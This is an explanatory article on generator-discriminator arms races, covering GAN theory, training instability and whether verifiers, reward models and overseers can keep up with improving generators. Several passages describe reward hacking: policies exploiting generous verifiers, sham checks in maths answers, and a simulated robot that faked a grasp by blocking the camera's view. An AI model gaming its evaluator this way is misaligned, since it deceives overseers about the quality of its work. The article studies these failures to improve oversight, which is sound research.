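# Generator-discriminator arms races in training, and whether oversight models can keep pace

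## What is a generator-discriminator arms race, and what would keeping pace mean?

A generator-discriminator arms race is a method of training two machine-learning models against each other. The generator produces outputs such as pictures, answers or computer code, and the discriminator scores them. Training pushes the generator towards higher scores and the discriminator towards scoring the newest outputs correctly, so each model's progress makes the other's task harder. The method became known in 2014 as a way of making realistic images. Related methods now train large language models, where the scoring model often also stands in for people, who cannot read every output and may not be able to tell good outputs from bad ones on hard problems. Relying on the scoring model in this way is safe only if its scores stay accurate as the generator gets better at producing outputs that score highly.

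Several kinds of model can do the scoring. A *discriminator*, in the strict sense, distinguishes the generator's outputs from reference examples such as human-written text. A *verifier* judges whether an output is correct. A *reward model* predicts how much people, or an AI system standing in for them, would like an output. *Evaluator* is the general term for all of these, and an *overseer* is an evaluator, human or model, that people rely on to keep the generator's behaviour acceptable. The *capability gap* is the difference between generator and evaluator in size, computing power or measured skill.

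### One round of the loop

Take a generator that answers school mathematics problems, and an evaluator that reads each worked answer and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate that the answer is right. One round goes like this:

1. The generator writes eight answers to the same problem.
2. The evaluator scores all eight.
3. The training algorithm slightly changes the generator's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour), so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.
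4. Some outside source says which of the new answers were really right, and the algorithm adjusts the evaluator's parameters until its scores agree better with those labels.

Suppose the evaluator has learned that right answers tend to be long and to end with a check of the result. A long wrong answer with a sham check will then outscore a short right one, and over many rounds the generator will drift towards sham checks. In step 4, the evaluator receives those answers labelled "wrong", and its scores for them fall. The generator can then raise its score only by getting the mathematics right or by finding another weakness in the evaluator, and nothing in the loop itself determines which it will do.

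*Co-training* means updating both models in this way, each on data that the other shapes. Many systems skip step 4 and freeze the evaluator, which takes fewer resources. But in experiments with language models, *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) found that a frozen verifier made more and more errors as the generator improved, while updating both models together reduced the errors.

The labels in step 4 matter as much as the updating. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) tested an image model's verifier that learns from its own labels. Over five rounds of 2,000 training steps, each update briefly restored some agreement with an outside panel of judges, but the peak fell from a rank correlation of 0.50 to 0.19 (1 means identical rankings). *Ground truth* is a source of correct labels that depends on neither model, such as an answer key.

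The loop is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to a high reward. Researchers call the generator the *policy*. In a video game, the reward is the player's score. Nobody can write a formula for "a helpful answer", so a reward model trained on people's judgements supplies the number instead.

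*Reward hacking* means raising the evaluator's score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The sham check is a small case of it. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, reduce the problem to a sum. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where automatic checks such as software tests supply the reward.) Let $p_G$ be the probability that the generator produces a correct answer, and $p_H$ the probability that it produces a wrong answer which the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the expected reward is

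$$p_G + p_H,$$

and training raises the total without regard to how it divides. To take invented figures, a generator that moves from 0.70 + 0.10 to 0.60 + 0.35 has raised its reward from 0.80 to 0.95 and has become worse at mathematics.

### Where the method comes from

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Their generator $G$ turned random noise $z$ into an image. Their discriminator $D$ returned the probability that an image $x$ came from a collection of real ones. Both models worked on a single quantity:

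$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over real images in the first term and over generated images in the second. The discriminator's updates raise the quantity by moving $D$ towards 1 on real images and towards 0 on generated ones, and the generator's updates lower it. In the experiments, the two models took turns, with one update each. Goodfellow (2016) later remarked in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that one can also see the discriminator as a teacher, since it gives the generator an estimate of how real and generated data differ.

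*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) extended the scheme from images to behaviour. Its discriminator compared a policy's actions with an expert's, and the policy learned from the discriminator's output.

A year later Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did without expert examples. People watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game and marked the one they preferred. A reward model learned to predict the choices, on the assumption that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

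$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip. Meanwhile the policy trained on the predicted reward, and its latest behaviour supplied the next clips. The objective is different from the counterfeiters' game, because the reward model learns to match human choices and gets no credit for telling the policy's behaviour from anyone else's. But the traffic between the two models is the same, and it turned out to matter. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring, and played volleys that repeated themselves endlessly.

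Reward models of this kind became a standard part of training language models. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists both frozen verifiers and verifiers that learn along with the policy, and notes a danger on either side: the policy learns to fool a weak verifier, and an overly strict one stifles exploration. Recent work has moved towards the learning kind:

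- *Cooper* (2025) co-trains the policy and the reward model, expressly to counter the reward hacking that a static reward model invites.
- *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) adds a discriminator to a system that plays chords along with a musician, to penalise chords that earn the task reward but sound unlike real music.
- *Right in the Right Way* (2026) returns to the question of 2014 with text in place of images. Its discriminator learns to separate human reference answers from a language model's answers, and it sees only those model answers that have already passed a check for correctness.

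### When an evaluator can only guess

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that if both models can be any function, their game has exactly one solution. The generator reproduces the distribution of the real data, and the discriminator $D$ returns ½ for every input because it can do no better than chance at telling real data from generated data.

For a generative adversarial network this is success, because the task was to produce images distributed like the real ones, and it is done if no function can tell the two collections apart. But an actual discriminator may output ½ because it is a poor classifier, and then its score is no evidence about the images.

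The problem is more serious for an overseer, because people rely on it to separate good outputs from bad ones, and an output can be bad even if the overseer doesn't object to it. If the overseer can only guess, the outputs may all be equally good, or they may still have faults it can no longer detect. Its scores would look the same in both cases.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a clear early example, in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object while human evaluators judged it from video. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. This fixed that particular trick, but someone had to notice it first. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a theoretical paper on learning from human feedback, describes the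 general problem. Training rewards whatever looks good to the human, so performance can come to look better than it is.

The two settings also differ in their supply of labels. Whoever trains a generative adversarial network always knows which images the generator made, so step 4 of the loop never runs short of correct labels. Labeling an overseer's training data requires knowing whether the outputs are good, which on hard tasks is what people wanted the overseer to determine.

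### Three tests of keeping pace

An evaluator can keep up with a generator in one respect and fall behind in another, so the phrase needs splitting up.

An evaluator passes the *signal test* if it still gives a useful training signal, meaning only that its scores differ from output to output, so that training has a direction to follow, whether or not it is the right one. Early in training, Goodfellow and colleagues' discriminator could reject every generated image with near-certainty, which left the generator with almost no information about how to improve. Too much approval has the same effect. In one experiment in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a verifier checked only whether an answer contained the right decision word. Soon every answer did, and every score was 1.000. Because the training method compared each answer with others in its group, there was nothing left to learn from.

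An evaluator passes the *accuracy test* if its verdicts stay correct while the generator is optimising against them. A good result on a fixed set of outputs is not enough, because training changes the outputs. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, cites a verifier working without reference answers whose rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the generator grew stronger. To run the test in practice, *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, suggests scoring the outputs with both the verifier used in training and a panel of verifiers the policy was not trained against, then reporting how many outputs the training verifier accepts but the panel rejects. This works as long as the panel does not share the training verifier's blind spots, but similar models might well share them.

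A verifier can also reach high accuracy because the outputs it judges are easy. *$V_1$* (2026), which trains one language model both to solve problems and to verify solutions, warns of a collapse in which the model writes empty solutions because they are easy to mark as wrong. The verdicts are then all correct, but the generator is useless. Accuracy figures therefore mean little without some account of how hard the outputs were to judge.

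An oversight arrangement passes the *audit test* if people can still find out whether the evaluator's verdicts are correct. The test applies to the whole arrangement, including the people, and passing depends partly on *legibility*, which is how easily a person or a weaker model can check an output and find its errors. An evaluator could be right about everything and still fail the test because nobody could confirm it.

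Moya and colleagues prove that when a fixed verifier accepts every correct answer, a monitor that reads only the training record cannot tell whether the verifier also accepts wrong ones. The proof compares two worlds with the same verifier and generator, where some accepted answers are wrong in only one of them. Because training uses the verifier's scores and never the true labels, the complete record of prompts, answers, scores and parameters has the same probability distribution in both worlds. The proof does not cover a record to which someone has added outside labels, so in practice some answers have to go to a judge other than the verifier.

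Outside checks can also become less informative if they sample only what the generator currently produces. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) argues that the more completely a policy masters part of a task, the less an audit of its outputs measures the verifier on that part. The sample contains hardly any failures, so it gives little evidence of whether the verifier would catch one. The verifier may have become worse at catching exactly the failures that will matter when the generator or its prompts change.

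### A rising score and a falling result

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* also measures a system that passes the signal test but fails the accuracy test. The experiment used an exact verifier as ground truth and several deliberately degraded ones. Starting from a true score of 0.731 on held-out problems, a policy trained for 150 steps against one verifier at a time, while the exact verifier scored it separately.

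| Verifier used in training | Its own score at the end | True score at the start | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | same as the true score | 0.731 | 0.871 (mean of two runs) |
| Degraded, too generous | 0.940 | 0.731 | 0.667 |

The policy kept increasing its reward from the generous verifier. According to the paper, it did this by exploiting the verifier's overly high scores for a kind of behaviour the policy was able to reach. A verifier's errors are presumably harmless when they concern outputs the generator never learns to produce.

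The held-out set had only 96 problems, so the fall from 0.731 to 0.667 could partly be chance. But the gap of 0.273 between the verifier's score and the true one is much too large to be chance, and so is the contrast with the exact verifier, under which the same policy improved by 0.140. A developer with only the generous verifier would have seen a score of 0.940 and no sign of a problem.

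## What does the two-player game settle on, and why does training often miss it?

The generous verifier in that experiment stayed fixed while the policy trained against it. In the 2014 image-generation game, the discriminator learns too, and Goodfellow and colleagues worked out where the game ends if both models play perfectly. Real training often ends somewhere else or never settles, and several of the reasons also apply to verifiers and reward models.

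### The best discriminator against a fixed generator

Suppose the generator stops changing for a while. Let $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ be the probability of image $x$ in the real collection, and $p_{\text{gen}}(x)$ its probability among the generator's outputs. Written as a sum over images, the objective of the game is

$$V(G, D) = \sum_x \left[\, p_{\text{data}}(x) \log D(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x) \log(1 - D(x)) \,\right],$$

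which the discriminator raises and the generator lowers. (Continuous data need an integral instead of a sum.) A discriminator that can be any function is free to take a different value at every image, which means that each term of the sum has its own maximum. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives $p_{\text{data}}(x)/D(x) = p_{\text{gen}}(x)/(1 - D(x))$, and therefore

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}.$$

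In words: mix real and generated images in equal numbers, and $D^*(x)$ is the fraction of the copies of $x$ that are real.

A toy case makes this concrete. Let every image show either a cat or a dog, with no other differences. The real collection is half cats and half dogs, but the generator produces cats 90% of the time. Then

$$D^*(\text{cat}) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.9} \approx 0.357, \qquad D^*(\text{dog}) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.1} \approx 0.833.$$

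If the discriminator has to label each image as real or generated, it does best by calling every cat generated and every dog real. This correctly labels 90% of the generated images and 50% of the real ones, for the highest possible accuracy of 70%.

The generated cats score low only because the generator makes too many of them. Goodfellow likewise explains in his tutorial that the generator's density is too low where the discriminator's output is large and too high where it is small. The right score for a cat therefore changes whenever the generator's mix of outputs changes. A verifier's job is different, because a correct answer to a mathematics problem stays correct however often the generator writes it.

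### What the generator is minimising

Goodfellow and colleagues put $D^*$ back into $V$ and found

$$V(G, D^*) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_{\text{gen}}).$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log(p(x)/q(x))$, which gives different answers depending on which distribution comes first. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains, avoids this by comparing both distributions with the average of the two, $m$:

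$$\mathrm{JSD}(p \,\|\, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q).$$

It is zero only when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, when they have no outcome in common.

For the cats and dogs, $m$ is 70% cats and 30% dogs. The two Kullback-Leibler terms are about 0.087 and 0.116, so the divergence is about 0.102 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). $V$ is then $-1.386 + 0.203 = -1.183$. The lowest value the generator can reach is $-\log 4 \approx -1.386$, and it can reach it only by producing cats and dogs in equal numbers. At that point $D^*$ is ½ for both animals and the discriminator's accuracy is 50%.

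Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that the game reaches this point if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the generator's distribution moves in sufficiently small steps that lower $V(G, D^*)$. For instance, a generator that goes from 90% cats to 80% halves the divergence to 0.051. The proof relies on $V$ being convex in the generator's probabilities, meaning that it has only one valley to settle in. Actual training adjusts the parameters of a neural network, and $V$ is not convex in those parameters. In practice, no one trains the discriminator to its optimum in every round either. Goodfellow and colleagues called this computationally prohibitive and warned that it would lead to overfitting on a finite dataset.

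*Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) shows that when the discriminator falls short of $D^*$, the generator minimises only a lower bound on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and that this bound equals the divergence only if the discriminator is optimal. For example, a discriminator that outputs ½ for every cat and dog gives a bound of 0, although the true divergence is 0.102. Because the bound can be lower than the true divergence, the generator can improve its score without getting closer to the data, which is a simple form of reward hacking.

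Overtraining the discriminator also causes problems. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) proves that finite sets of real and generated samples have no members in common, with probability 1, even when both come from the same continuous distribution. A discriminator can therefore reach zero training error by memorising the samples and scoring the real ones 1 and the generated ones 0. According to the paper, training on finite data pushes the discriminator towards this solution and away from $D^*$, however large the training set is.

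### What a discriminator of limited size cannot detect

*Generalized Dual Discriminator GANs* (2025) states the standard condition for the Jensen-Shannon result, which is that the class of possible discriminators has to be "rich enough". In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) asked what happens when this condition fails and the discriminator is a neural network with $p$ parameters.

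They measured the distance between two distributions by how well the best such network can separate them. Their first theorem concerns samples. If the number of samples $m$ from each distribution satisfies

$$m \geq \frac{c\,p\,\Delta^2 \log(L L_\phi\, p/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2},$$

then the distance between the samples is within $\epsilon$ of the distance between the full distributions, with probability at least $1 - e^{-p}$. Here $c$ is a constant, $\Delta$ limits the size of the terms in the objective, and $L$ and $L_\phi$ limit how quickly the terms can change. The intuition is that networks with $p$ parameters do not come in very many meaningfully different versions, so a moderate number of samples is enough to estimate the average score of every one of them.

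This is good news for training, since success on the training images carries over to new ones. But it has an awkward corollary. Take $m$ real images and build a generator that does nothing except reproduce them at random. By the theorem, no discriminator with $p$ parameters can separate this generator from the full real distribution by more than $\epsilon$. The number of different images it needs is roughly

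$$\frac{p}{\epsilon^2},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. Doubling the size of the discriminator doubles the number, and halving the tolerance $\epsilon$ quadruples it. The real distribution may contain vastly more variety than that. Showing the discriminator more real images does not help, because the limit comes from its capacity. Arora and colleagues cite follow-up experiments by Arora and Zhang that confirmed the lack of diversity in practice.

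They also suggest that if the human visual cortex works like a network of moderate size, images that pass this weaker test should look realistic to people even if the generator has not learned the true distribution.

More generally, approval from every evaluator of a given size is evidence only about the properties that evaluators of that size can measure. The theorem does not show that a verifier would accept a wrong answer, because every image in the construction is genuine and the only fault is that there are too few different ones. An evaluator that judges answers one at a time could have very limited capacity and still be right about all of them, if the task is easy enough to check.

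Arora and colleagues also proved that a mixture of about $p \log(p/\epsilon)/\epsilon^2$ generators can match the real distribution so closely that no discriminator with $p$ parameters does noticeably better than guessing. This holds for any real distribution, as long as single generators are flexible enough to produce any one chosen image. The mixture fits into a single network with on the order of $p^2$ parameters, so a winning position exists once the generator is big enough compared with the discriminator. They did not prove that training would find it, and they say that convergence "remains widely open".

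### Why training can go in circles

Some games have no resting point when each player must pick one fixed strategy. Rock-paper-scissors is the usual example, and Arora and colleagues note that one can turn it into a small generator-discriminator game. Training can also fail when a resting point exists, as an exercise in Goodfellow's tutorial shows.

One player controls a number $x$ and tries to make the product $f = xy$ small. The other controls $y$ and tries to make it large. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, where neither can gain by moving alone. Now let both players take a gradient step of size $h$ at the same moment, each in the direction that helps most given where the other stands:

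$$x_{\text{new}} = x - hy, \qquad y_{\text{new}} = y + hx.$$

Squaring and adding gives

$$x_{\text{new}}^2 + y_{\text{new}}^2 = (1 + h^2)(x^2 + y^2),$$

so every step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1 + h^2}$. With $h = 0.1$ the distance grows by about 0.5% per step, and after 100 steps it has grown by 64%. Play spirals outward. With infinitely small steps it would follow a circle for ever, and if the players take turns, each responding to the other's newest move, it stays on a closed loop. In none of these cases does it approach zero, although both players are following their gradients correctly.

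Real networks are far more complicated than two numbers, so the exercise does not prove that they must behave this way. Goodfellow wrote in 2016 that there was no theoretical argument that these games should or should not converge. He observed that in practice they often oscillate, with the generator moving from one kind of sample to another without settling.

### When one player is too far ahead

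A generator learns from the slope of the discriminator's score, which indicates what small changes would make an image look more real. If the discriminator separates real images from generated ones too well, the slope can vanish.

Part of the problem is the generator's original loss, $\log(1 - D)$. The discriminator computes a raw number $a$ and converts it into a probability $D$ between 0 and 1. As $a$ changes, the generator's loss changes at the rate $-D$. If the discriminator gives a generated image a 0.001 chance of being real, the generator receives a gradient about a thousandth of its maximum size when it most needs to improve. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed having the generator maximise $\log D$ instead, which changes at the rate $1 - D$, or 0.999 in this case. They point out that this does not change the game's resting point.

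Arjovsky and Bottou, in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), traced the problem to the data. Real and generated images each fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel grids. If the two regions do not touch, a perfect discriminator exists that scores every real image 1 and every generated image 0. To test how easily training finds one, they froze a partly trained generator and trained a new discriminator against it from scratch. Accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even when the generator had trained for 25 passes through the data and produced very good samples.

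Switching to $\log D$ only partly helps. *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021) summarises Arjovsky and Bottou's results, which show that the original loss gives vanishing gradients when the two regions don't overlap, while the alternative gives unstable and uninformative ones. The generator gets strong gradients again, but they may not move its output towards real images. Arjovsky and Bottou proposed adding noise to both the real and generated images so that the two regions overlap, then reducing the noise as training goes on.

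A discriminator that is too weak causes a different problem, because its feedback to the generator has little relation to the data. *GAN Training Pitfalls* (Fuge, 2025) demonstrates both imbalances using small networks and real data made up of clusters of points arranged around a ring. Fuge made one player stronger by giving it a higher learning rate (larger training steps).

| Run | Learning rate, generator | Learning rate, discriminator | Discriminator's loss at the end | Diversity of samples at the end |
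|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator much faster | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.394 | 0.062 |
| Generator faster | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 1.370 | 0.343 |
| Discriminator faster, with a limit on its steepness | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 1.382 | 4.610 |

A discriminator that outputs ½ for everything has a loss of $2 \log 2 \approx 1.386$. The second and third runs both end very close to that value, but the third run's samples are more than ten times as diverse, so no one could have told from the discriminator's loss alone which run had gone well.

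The runs are not a controlled comparison. The third limited steepness, but it also lasted twice as long as the others and used different learning rates. The very slow generator in the first may simply have had too little training.

### Mode collapse and forgetting

*Mode collapse* means that the generator produces only a few of the kinds of output found in the data. According to Goodfellow, complete collapse is rare. More often the generator makes many images with the same colours or textures, or several views of the same dog.

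In the cats and dogs example, when the generator again starts with 90% cats, a dog scores 0.833 and a cat 0.357. If the generator trains for a long time against these fixed scores, its best option is to produce only dogs, even though this raises the divergence from the real data from 0.102 to 0.216. When the discriminator retrains, a dog scores 0.333 and a cat scores 1. The generator then switches to producing only cats, the scores swap, and the cycle repeats without end.

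Goodfellow explains this by the order of play. In the intended game, $\min_G \max_D V$, the discriminator has already adapted to the generator, and the generator's best choice is to reproduce the data. In the reversed game, $\max_D \min_G V$, the generator responds to a fixed discriminator, and its best choice is to produce whichever single image the discriminator currently rates most real. Simultaneous gradient steps favour neither order, and Goodfellow writes that they often behave like the reversed game. Goodfellow and colleagues had warned in 2014 against training the generator too much between updates to the discriminator.

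*Unrolled GANs*, a method by Metz and colleagues that Goodfellow describes, repair the order directly by making the generator's update account for how the discriminator would respond over its next few training steps. A full response would take tens of thousands of steps, but looking ahead ten or fewer already reduced the collapse noticeably. Another method, *minibatch features*, lets the discriminator compare each image with a batch of others, because a discriminator that processes one image at a time has no direct way to detect that a thousand images are nearly the same.

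*Forgetting* makes the cycles possible. A discriminator that trains only on the newest outputs loses the ability to reject older ones, so a strategy it once defeated starts to work again. In the toy case, the discriminator marks dogs down while the generator is producing only dogs, then gives them a perfect score one round later. This is correct behaviour in the 2014 game, because $D^*$ depends on what the generator produces now. It would be an error for a verifier to forget in this way, because an answer with a sham check is wrong whether or not the generator has produced one recently.

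### The same failures in evolutionary computation

Evolutionary computation improves a population of candidate programs by keeping the ones that score best and varying them at random. *Competitive coevolution* uses two populations, which *Towards Distributed Coevolutionary GANs* (2018) calls solutions and tests. Solutions score by passing tests, and tests score when solutions fail them. The paper compares this with adversarial training and examines whether combining the two methods would avoid some of the ways gradient training breaks down.

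Cycling looks much the same in both fields. Suppose strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Selection against current opponents can then lead through all three and back to the first. Each winner beats the one it replaced, but there is no overall progress.

*Disengagement* corresponds to the vanishing gradient. Suppose twenty solutions face twenty tests and fail all of them. Every solution scores 0 and every test scores 20, so selection cannot favor any member of either population. Both populations then drift at random, and the tests stop improving because they have won every contest. Gradient training can sometimes recover because even a confident discriminator usually gives slightly different scores to different images, and a change of loss can amplify those differences, whereas the tied scores here have no differences to amplify.

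Researchers in this tradition deal with both problems by varying the opponents. *Coevolution of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) evaluates each generator against the $k$ best discriminators of the previous generation, and each discriminator against the $k$ best generators. Testing every generator against every discriminator would give more variety, but it is slow because there are so many pairs. *Analyzing the Components of Distributed Coevolutionary GAN Training* (2020) pairs each network with random opponents from neighbouring groups, then replaces the generator and the discriminator that have the worst losses. A generator that must do well against several discriminators gains less from a trick that fools only one of them.

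Arora and colleagues arrived at a similar method from theory. They trained five generators and five discriminators together, with learned weights on each, to produce small colour photographs. The mixture reached 7.72 on the *inception score*, an automatic measure of image quality and variety, compared with 7.16 for a single pair and 11.24 for the real photographs. A single pair with about five times as many parameters scored only 7.34, so most of the gain seems to come from having several players rather than from the extra size.

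### What the remedies change

The best-known remedy replaces the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Imagine that every real image sits at position 0 on a line and every generated one at position $\theta$. Unless $\theta$ is exactly 0, the distributions do not overlap and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is $\log 2$. It is the same at a distance of 100 as at 0.01, so the generator cannot tell whether it is getting closer. The Wasserstein distance in this case is simply $|\theta|$, which shrinks steadily as the generator approaches the data. As Arora and colleagues define it, it is

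$$d_W(p, q) = \sup_{D} \left| \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[D(x)] \right|,$$

where $D$ ranges over functions whose output never changes faster than their input. Under this limit a discriminator can't have a cliff between real and generated images with flat ground on either side. It has to slope, and the slope tells the generator which way to go.

A neural network does not automatically satisfy such a limit. *Gradient penalties* enforce it approximately by adding a penalty term to the discriminator's loss when its output changes too steeply. *Spectral normalisation*, the technique in Fuge's third run, rescales the discriminator's layers for the same purpose. Neither removes the capacity limit that Arora and colleagues found. They point out that training in practice still minimises the distance as measured by a network of limited size.

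Penalties also help against circling. In the game $f = xy$, let $y$ stand for the discriminator and subtract a penalty, so that the game becomes $xy - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}y^2$. As long as play still spirals, each step now multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by

$$\sqrt{1 - h_D(\lambda - h_G)}$$

on average, where $h_G$ and $h_D$ are the learning rates of generator and discriminator. If $\lambda$ is larger than $h_G$, the factor is below 1 and play spirals inward. With both rates at 0.1 and $\lambda = 0.5$, about 13% of the original distance remains after 100 steps. Without the penalty the factor is $\sqrt{1 + h_D h_G}$, which is above 1 for any pair of learning rates. Separate learning rates alone therefore do not stabilise this game.

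Becker, Pandit and colleagues (2023), in *Local Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, found the same pattern in a richer model. Their generator moves a set of points towards the real data points, and their discriminator is a smooth function of adjustable width $\sigma$. When the generated points are already close, and the real point they surround carries more probability than they do, training is stable if

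$$h_D < \frac{2}{\lambda} \qquad \text{and} \qquad h_G < \lambda\sigma^2.$$

A slower generator and a smoother discriminator both make the second condition easier to meet. The analysis applies only near the solution, so it doesn't show whether training will reach it from a bad start.

Letting the discriminator learn faster also keeps it closer to $D^*$, so the generator follows something close to the true divergence. *Dissecting adaptive methods in GANs* (Jelassi, Dobre and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Heusel and colleagues that Adam, a common training algorithm, converges locally when the discriminator's steps are much larger than the generator's.

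*Replay* trains the discriminator on a store of old outputs along with new ones, so that it can still detect strategies it has already learned to catch. If its data contain one round of only dogs and one of only cats, it scores both animals at ½, and the generator gains nothing by switching back. But these scores reflect the average of past generators, so they don't correct a current generator that still makes only cats. Verifiers avoid this problem because an old wrong answer is still labeled "wrong", and replay uses only memory, training time and some of their capacity.

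### Do the players need balancing?

Berthelot, Schumm and Metz (2017), in *BEGAN*, called it "crucial" to maintain a balance between the generator's and the discriminator's losses, and built a controller to do so. Their discriminator compresses an image and reconstructs it. It trains to reconstruct real images well and generated ones badly, while the generator trains to produce images that it reconstructs well. Let $\mathcal{L}(x)$ be the reconstruction error on a real image and $\mathcal{L}(G(z))$ the error on a generated one. The method aims to keep the second at a chosen fraction $\gamma$ of the first. A weight $k$ between 0 and 1 sets how hard the discriminator works against generated images, and after every step

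$$k_{\text{new}} = k + 0.001\,\big(\gamma\,\mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}(G(z))\big).$$

$k$ adjusts to keep the two networks in balance. If the generated images become too easy to reconstruct, the generator is ahead, so $k$ rises and the discriminator's loss gives more weight to reconstructing them poorly. If they become too hard to reconstruct, $k$ falls.

Berthelot and colleagues tested the controller on photographs of faces, using networks they had made unequal by shrinking either the discriminator's internal representation or the generator's noise input. Training stayed stable in both cases. Shrinking the generator's input had surprisingly little effect on image quality, but the images got worse when the discriminator had too little capacity. The controller can evidently keep training stable with a weak discriminator, but it doesn't make the discriminator better at evaluating images.

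In 2016 Goodfellow doubted that the two players should be balanced, and wrote that nobody had convincingly shown this to be desirable and feasible. The generator learns from the discriminator's estimate of how real and generated data differ, and that estimate is right only if the discriminator is optimal ($D^*$). He therefore argued that a much stronger discriminator should do no harm. For a vanishing gradient he recommended changing the loss, and for an overconfident discriminator, *one-sided label smoothing*, which trains it towards 0.9 instead of 1 on real images. (The label for generated images stays at 0, because raising it would reward the generator for repeating what it already produces.) He admitted that the evidence for his view was thin, since giving the discriminator extra training steps usually brought no clear improvement.

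Experiments by Jelassi and colleagues count against the strong form of his argument. They trained an image generator many times, varying the ratio of the discriminator's learning rate to the generator's. When the discriminator's rate was much higher, training came closer to an equilibrium, but the images were poor. For this network and dataset, the best images came from runs that did not converge, in which the discriminator's rate was 0.1 to 1 times the generator's.

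They also proved that, in a simplified case with two kinds of data, ordinary gradient steps end in mode collapse at any reasonable pair of learning rates, because one network always learns much faster than the other. In the same case, rescaling every step to a standard length makes the two networks learn at the same pace, and the generator learns each kind of data just after the discriminator does. The proof uses a linear generator and a very simple discriminator, but the same rescaling also recovered most of Adam's advantage on real images.

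The two sides partly mean different things by balance. Goodfellow argued against limiting the discriminator's accuracy, and none of these results shows that an accurate discriminator is harmful in itself. Jelassi and colleagues equalised the pace of learning, which matters because a generator can follow a discriminator only if the discriminator doesn't change too much between steps. An evaluator can be highly accurate and still change gradually. This is useful for someone who wants an overseer as well as a training signal, because it suggests that they can slow the evaluator's changes without giving up its accuracy.

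### Adversarial losses in 2025 and 2026

Work on the image game continues. *Generalized Dual Discriminator GANs* studies a version with two discriminators, and *Multi-population GAN Training* (2025) analyses coevolutionary algorithms for the game. In some newer systems, such as the 2025 musical accompaniment system and the one in *Right in the Right Way*, a discriminator supplies only part of the training signal.

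An image generator receives the slope of the discriminator's score, which indicates how to adjust every pixel. Words, however, are discrete and cannot change by a small amount, which Goodfellow listed in 2016 as an obstacle to using the method for language. One workaround he named was reinforcement learning, in which the generator receives only the score. A smooth slope then helps the generator much less, while replay, separate learning rates and a pool of varied opponents work as before.

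## Is checking an output easier than producing it?

Anyone who relies on an overseer weaker than the generator assumes that answers are easier to check than to produce. Factoring is an especially clear example. No known method can find the two prime factors of a well-chosen 600-digit number in a reasonable time, but any laptop can multiply two proposed factors and compare the result with the original number.

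### What a weak judge can settle in theory

Complexity theory sorts problems by how quickly the required computation grows with the size of the input. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. For example, a filled-in grid is a certificate that a sudoku has a solution. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would make their certificates easier to check than to find, but nobody has proved it.

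*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares ways of training a model to complexity classes. If people can produce the right answers, a model can learn from their examples, which corresponds to P. If people can only recognise a right answer, reinforcement learning can still reward it, which corresponds to NP. The NP case assumes that a certificate exists, that the generator can find it and that the judge checks it without mistakes.

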